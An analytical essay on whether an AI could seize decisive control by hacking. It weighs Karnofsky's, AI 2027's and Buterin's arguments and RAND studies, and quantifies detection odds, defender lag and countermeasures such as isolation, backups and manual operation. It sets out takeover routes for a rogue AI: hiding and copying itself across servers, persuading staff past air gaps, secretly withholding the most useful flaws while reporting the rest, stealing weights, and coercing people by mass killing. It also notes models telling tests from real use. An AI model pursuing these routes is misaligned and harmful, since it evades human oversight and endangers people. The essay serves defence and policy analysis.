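Attackers will probably have usable flaws for years, at least in neglected systems. Whether an AI could use them to seize decisive control before people respond is a harder question, because a takeover requires much more than a way in. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. An AI can find many usable weaknesses that defenders have not closed.
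2. Those weaknesses lie in systems that matter.
3. The AI can use them widely before anyone responds.
4. Its control survives the response.
5. Control of computers gives it decisive power over people and physical resources.

All five have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 33% chance. Proving beyond doubt that there are many weaknesses in important systems would raise that only to 51%.

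*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, makes the general case that AI systems could defeat humanity, setting aside why they would attack. Karnofsky thinks human-level AI would be dangerous enough because there could be so much of it, though he also mentions the familiar story in which a vastly superhuman AI can, among other things, hack software all over the world. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second, so the computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

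Hacking is a secondary part of this account. AIs might use security holes in a company's servers to hide what they are doing there, or a single AI might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself. They would then make money, recruit human allies and acquire property until they had a base that people could not easily shut down.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a more detailed fictional story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In February 2027 of the story, thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-2 can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. By August, American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". But in the darker of the story's two endings, the AI that takes over, Agent-5, gains power by giving excellent advice and lobbying well, not by hacking. At the end of 2027 it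 could plausibly stage a coup, but it doesn't because people could still "pull the plug". Its successor, which it designs with a Chinese AI, kills almost everyone only in mid-2030, after people have let the AIs build a huge robot economy.

Neither account therefore relies on a sudden takeover by hacking. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes an idea closer to this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He writes that many pessimists assume nobody could stop the leading AI from hacking every other country's defences at once, but he thinks defence will win in the long run.

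### Weaknesses in the systems that matter

Karnofsky had little evidence in 2022 that security holes were widespread. He called this his general impression and cited lists of serious breaches, expert quotations and a cartoon. The evidence is much stronger now because AI searches have found thousands of vulnerabilities, and repeated searches of Firefox and curl have kept finding more.

Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws in the short term. Once such tools are widely available, though, he expects developers to run them on every change and remove all the flaws before release. He cites a falling trend in mistakes per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence about ordinary software because the trend came from a survey compiled by an AI research tool and assumes top-quality security practices.

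Buterin also makes a better argument, which is that if the hundred million superintelligent copies *AI 2027* describes, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, could not produce secure code, then superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario claims. This is a good reason to expect new code to be secure in a world with superintelligence, but it applies less well to old machines, such as the printers that no longer get updates and so would not receive even a perfect new version of the image library.

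Buterin expects some flaws to remain even in new code, for two reasons. It can be hard to specify what people want a program to do, and where little is at stake, companies will spend some of their gains on extra features instead of security. He argues that neither reason applies to flaws that would let an attacker take control of the systems that keep people alive.

*AI 2027* gives an example that supports his view. When the American president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI site, they do no serious immediate damage, because the site has no outside connections and its internal networks are separate. But the most important systems are not always the best maintained. Factories and hospitals, for example, are slow to patch theirs.

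Which systems matter also depends on what the attacker wants. For the AIs Karnofsky describes, some of the most valuable targets are the servers they run on, where they could hide and run more copies of themselves. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, which gives this part of the argument some support. In *AI 2027*, the developer puts its AI in charge of the company's cybersecurity, a position in which it would hardly need a software flaw.

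### Acting before anyone responds

AI agents can attack many targets in parallel, as August's campaign against schools and offices showed. But breaking into many places is easier than taking control of the particular systems a takeover requires.

A sudden takeover requires an AI to break into many systems at once, whereas an ordinary attacker may need only one open flaw. Suppose that to control a country, an AI has to capture some or all of 20 systems, such as power grids, telephone networks, military command and the largest data centres. The table shows its chances of succeeding if the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others.

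| Chance of capturing each system | Captures all 20 | Captures at least 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 80% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

If an AI had to capture 20 systems and its chance at each were independent of the others, it would be more likely to fail than succeed even with a 95% chance per system. If it needed only 15 of the 20, an 80% chance at each would make success likely. Shared software would make the outcomes less independent, so the AI might capture all 20 through one flaw, or none. Nobody knows how many systems a real takeover would require.

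In discussing biological weapons, Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The same reasoning applies to hacking, but it holds only if the AI expects to do better by waiting. An AI that expects its developer to replace or retrain it next month has less to lose from a failed attack.

The AI could also break in slowly and wait until it had enough access to strike everywhere at once, but somebody might notice it first. If it hides in 20 systems for six months, and each system's staff have a 1% chance per month of detecting it, it has a 30% chance of going unnoticed in all of them. If it hides in 200 systems, the chance falls to about 1 in 170,000.

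However, one discovery might not expose the whole plan, because the staff could mistake the intruder for an ordinary criminal. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which people played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many also thought that current capabilities would be inadequate and that a rogue AI, if responsible, might already have spread too far for an effective response.

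### Keeping control

Karnofsky concedes that people could greatly reduce the number of AIs by shutting down the few places where most AI servers are. He answers that the AIs could first set up a base elsewhere, perhaps on property that officially belongs to a human ally. By his figures, if people shut down 99% of the computing power, the rest could still run three million AI copies.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three ways the United States might fight an AI that had already spread around the world. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings might protect much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for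 an attack.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there. But other computers keep copies of the system's records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the physical network would be even harder because it has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

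The third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable.

This supports the idea that a well-established AI could survive, but Vermeer assumes the AI has already spread or is about to. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, and suggests that cutting power would often be better than a nuclear pulse. An AI that depends on a few large data centres would be much easier to stop than one with copies everywhere.

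Owners can also remove an intruder by restoring their systems from backups. This works only if the backup is older than the break-in, and it brings back any flaw the system had when the owner made the backup. Suppose restoring a system takes ten days, during which the AI keeps control. If the AI retakes the system after one day on average, it has control 91% of the time. If the owner closes enough flaws that retaking it takes 100 days on average, the figure falls to 9%. Backups are therefore most useful to an owner who can also find and close the AI's way in.

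Disconnecting a system from outside networks makes it harder for the AI to capture the system and to send it instructions afterwards. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent* that safeguards based on the limits of physics and mathematics could delay even a superintelligent attacker and make it easier to detect. One of their examples is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key used only once. No amount of computing power can break this encryption if the key is made and guarded properly. Most encryption relies on calculations that people believe are too hard to carry out, and the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December show that such beliefs can be wrong.

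An AI might get around isolation by persuading someone to let it in. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve important actions. If the AI had a 10% chance of persuading each of four people, independently, its chance of persuading all four would be 1 in 10,000.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to their work, welcomes this idea but doubts that existing safeguards are good enough. Human attackers have already got past many of them, as when Stuxnet reached isolated equipment in Iran. The reply also points out that improving and rechecking security could take years, which is too long if AI advances quickly. Both sides could be right, because a barrier that eventually fails may still hold long enough to defeat a plan that depends on speed.

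### Power over people and physical resources

An AI that captured and kept most of the important computers would still need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, which people mostly provide today. Karnofsky expects this dependence to shrink as people put AIs in charge of companies, robots and weapons. AIs could also hire, deceive or threaten people.

Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports a more sceptical analysis. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tried to describe how an AI could cause human extinction, and concluded that doing so would be very hard but not impossible for an AI. It would need to aim for extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep operating without human support. Even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors.

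Extinction, however, is much harder to cause than takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control could carry out the rest of its plan without hurrying, and could order some people to act against others. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would have to kill everyone quickly, but it assumes that the AI can gain lasting control. For that, the AI would still need physical systems, and either people who obey it or machines that can replace them.

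Manual controls make a utility's computers less useful to an attacker. If a water company's staff can open valves and run pumps by hand, an AI that takes over the control computers can interrupt the supply but can't dictate who gets water. The staff can also leave the computers off for longer. If they can supply 70% of customers by hand, the company might keep going for weeks while specialists check every machine. A company with no manual controls and only two days' reserves may have to reconnect its computers before anyone knows whether the AI is still in them.

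Manual operation also makes it harder for an AI to keep control. Vermeer's main worry about shutting down the internet is that people now depend on it for industry, finance, public safety and much else, so a shutdown might hurt them more than the AI. Their threat to disconnect is more credible if they can run more of these services by hand. But manual operation requires trained staff and working equipment, and some tasks, such as processing a country's card payments, can't be done by hand.

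An AI with physical force of its own could win even if computers were well protected. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies to Buterin that a power grid resistant to superintelligent hacking would not be enough to save France, which would also have to defeat a huge army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, factories are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo is right, secure computers alone wouldn't prevent a takeover, but the AI's decisive advantage would come from machinery that people let it build over several years rather than from hacking.

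### The gap between attacker and defender

The danger an attacker poses depends little on the total number of flaws, because most of them may be beyond anyone's ability to find and exploit. It depends on how much more capable the attacker is than the AI that defenders have already used to search for flaws, provided they have also written and installed the fixes.

Suppose a widely used program has 5,000 flaws. Old tools can find 400 of them, and every three months of AI progress makes it possible to find another 100. The best model that defenders have used can find 1,000, including those 400, and careful owners have installed fixes for 95% of the 1,000.

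| Attacker | Flaws the attacker can find | Of these, closed | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model two years ahead of the defenders' | 1,800 | 950 | 850 |
| Model three months ahead | 1,100 | 950 | 150 |
| Old tools, careful owner | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Old tools, owner who installs no fixes | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If the program had 50,000 flaws instead of 5,000, but no current model could find the extra ones, the figures in the table would not change. An attacker with old tools can use more than twice as many flaws against the careless owner as an attacker with a model three months ahead can use against the careful owner.

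**A model far ahead of all others.** The takeover argument is strongest in this case, because the attacker can use hundreds of flaws that defenders cannot find, and can find new ones after they restore their systems. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Option control* describes the stronger view that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. The main counterexamples are isolation and manual operation, which can protect a system even if defenders haven't found its flaws.

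If rivals are only a few months apart, the attacker can still break into many places but is less likely to capture nearly everything at once. Kokotajlo thinks that, in a period of very rapid progress, defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. In the same discussion, Tom Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems acceptable because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. They may both be right about different stages of a takeover, since a six-month lead matters more in hacking than in building an army.

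Rivals help only if their AIs side with people. In *AI 2027*, China's AI is only a few months behind, but it also has goals its makers did not intend, and the two AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, considers such deals likely if no superintelligent AI is on humanity's side. Davidson answers that one of the AIs might instead expose the others in return for a reward from people. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough.

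Many schools and small companies today run unpatched systems that attackers can break into with old tools. This allows a great deal of crime and disruption, but only against those who have neglected their machines, and controlling those machines may give the attacker little power over anyone else. The danger is greater if the neglected machines run a power grid or hold the only copy of a powerful AI model.

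Real defenders lag behind attackers by more than the gap between their models, because they also need time to find weaknesses and to write and install fixes. Suppose the defenders' model is three months behind the attacker's, their search takes a month, and each fix takes two months to write, as it did for the image library. Phones that update within a week are about six months behind the attacker. The hospital, which needed another five months to install the fix, is 11 months behind, and the printers fall further behind every month.

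The faster AI improves, the further behind such delays leave defenders. If AI's ability doubled every six months, the hospital would face an attacker about 3.6 times as capable as the AI behind its defences. If it doubled every three months, the attacker would be nearly 13 times as capable. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that steady exponential growth would preserve the ratio between leaders and followers, while faster growth would widen it. In the worst case, one developer would make a sudden leap and use it to find further improvements before anyone else.

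The evidence from 2026 mostly fits the case where rival developers are a few months apart. Epoch AI's estimates put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the two companies found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other. But both used unreleased models for that work, so for a time most defenders had nothing comparable.

The gap may also be hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Defenders who think they are three months behind might be much further behind.

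### Whether defences will harden in time

If defenders keep getting new models first, few flaws may be left by the time stronger attackers appear. In an extreme form of this argument, Buterin expects that developers will eventually find every flaw before they release their software.

Giving maintainers early access to a new AI model protects only the systems that install the resulting fixes. Suppose the model can find 500 flaws in a program that phones, hospitals and printers all use, and maintainers fix 400 of them before attackers get the model. Phones that install 99% of the fixes still have 104 flaws, a hospital that installs 60% has 260, and printers that install none have all 500. The printers may be less safe than before, because weaker attackers can study the published fixes to learn what the 400 flaws are.

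Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, doubts that people will prepare in time. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he asks why, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by AI. Anthropic has since provided a partial counterexample in cybersecurity by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, before any general release. But by November, maintainers had released fixes for only about an eighth of Anthropic's reports, which gives some support to his doubts about follow-through.

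Defenders also can't search their software for weaknesses with a model that its developer keeps to itself. In *AI 2027*, the leading company withholds Agent-2 from the public, partly because the model is dangerous and partly to speed up the company's own research. If such a model were the attacker, it could still find weaknesses that defenders had missed, even if they had generous early access to less capable models.

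Defenders given early access to the attacking model could not rely on it to report every flaw it found. Another commenter, abramdemski, points out that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to the same coalition, so they could supply poor defences or none. An AI planning a takeover might report 95% of the flaws and keep the most useful 5% for itself. Defenders could check the fixes it supplied, but they would need an independent search of similar quality to find the flaws it left out.

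Some preparation would help whichever AI turned out to be the attacker. Participants in the exercise run by Smith and colleagues prioritized more resilient infrastructure, faster analysis of attacks and a detailed plan made in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes. Backup controls and practice at working without computers would help even if defenders did not know which flaws an attacker had found.

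### Slower outcomes

Many of the same weaknesses could cause serious harm without a sudden takeover.

| Outcome | Must the attacker capture many systems at once? | Must its control survive a response? | Can backups undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Yes | Yes | Only if owners also close the way in |
| Theft of an AI model | No | No | No |
| Lasting hidden access | No | No, if nobody notices | Only after somebody notices |
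| Repeated large disruptions | No | No | Often, but not harm already done |

Theft may be the easiest of these to complete. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained AI, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in under two hours, with the help of someone who has legitimate access. The company notices quickly, but it can't get the copy back. A theft can also bring a weak attacker almost level with the leader, at least until the leader builds a better model.

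Hidden access requires patience instead of speed. BUSBY's zero-days stayed secret for an average of almost seven years, though using a flaw carries more risk of discovery than keeping it. An AI could use such access to read private plans, divert money or learn which officials to influence. In most of Karnofsky's account, the AIs are similarly patient, avoiding trouble while their numbers and resources grow. A long period of hidden access could also prepare for a sudden attack, so the final step might be quick even though the whole takeover took years.

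Large disruptions don't require lasting control. An attacker who shuts down a region's power for three days, loses access and returns through another flaw a month later could do enormous damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers a worse possibility, in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population and frightens everyone else into obeying. Such a takeover would require only enough control to make people believe that the AI could strike again. People who could disconnect their essential systems and run them by hand would have less reason to give in, though this would not protect them from weapons that the AI already controlled.
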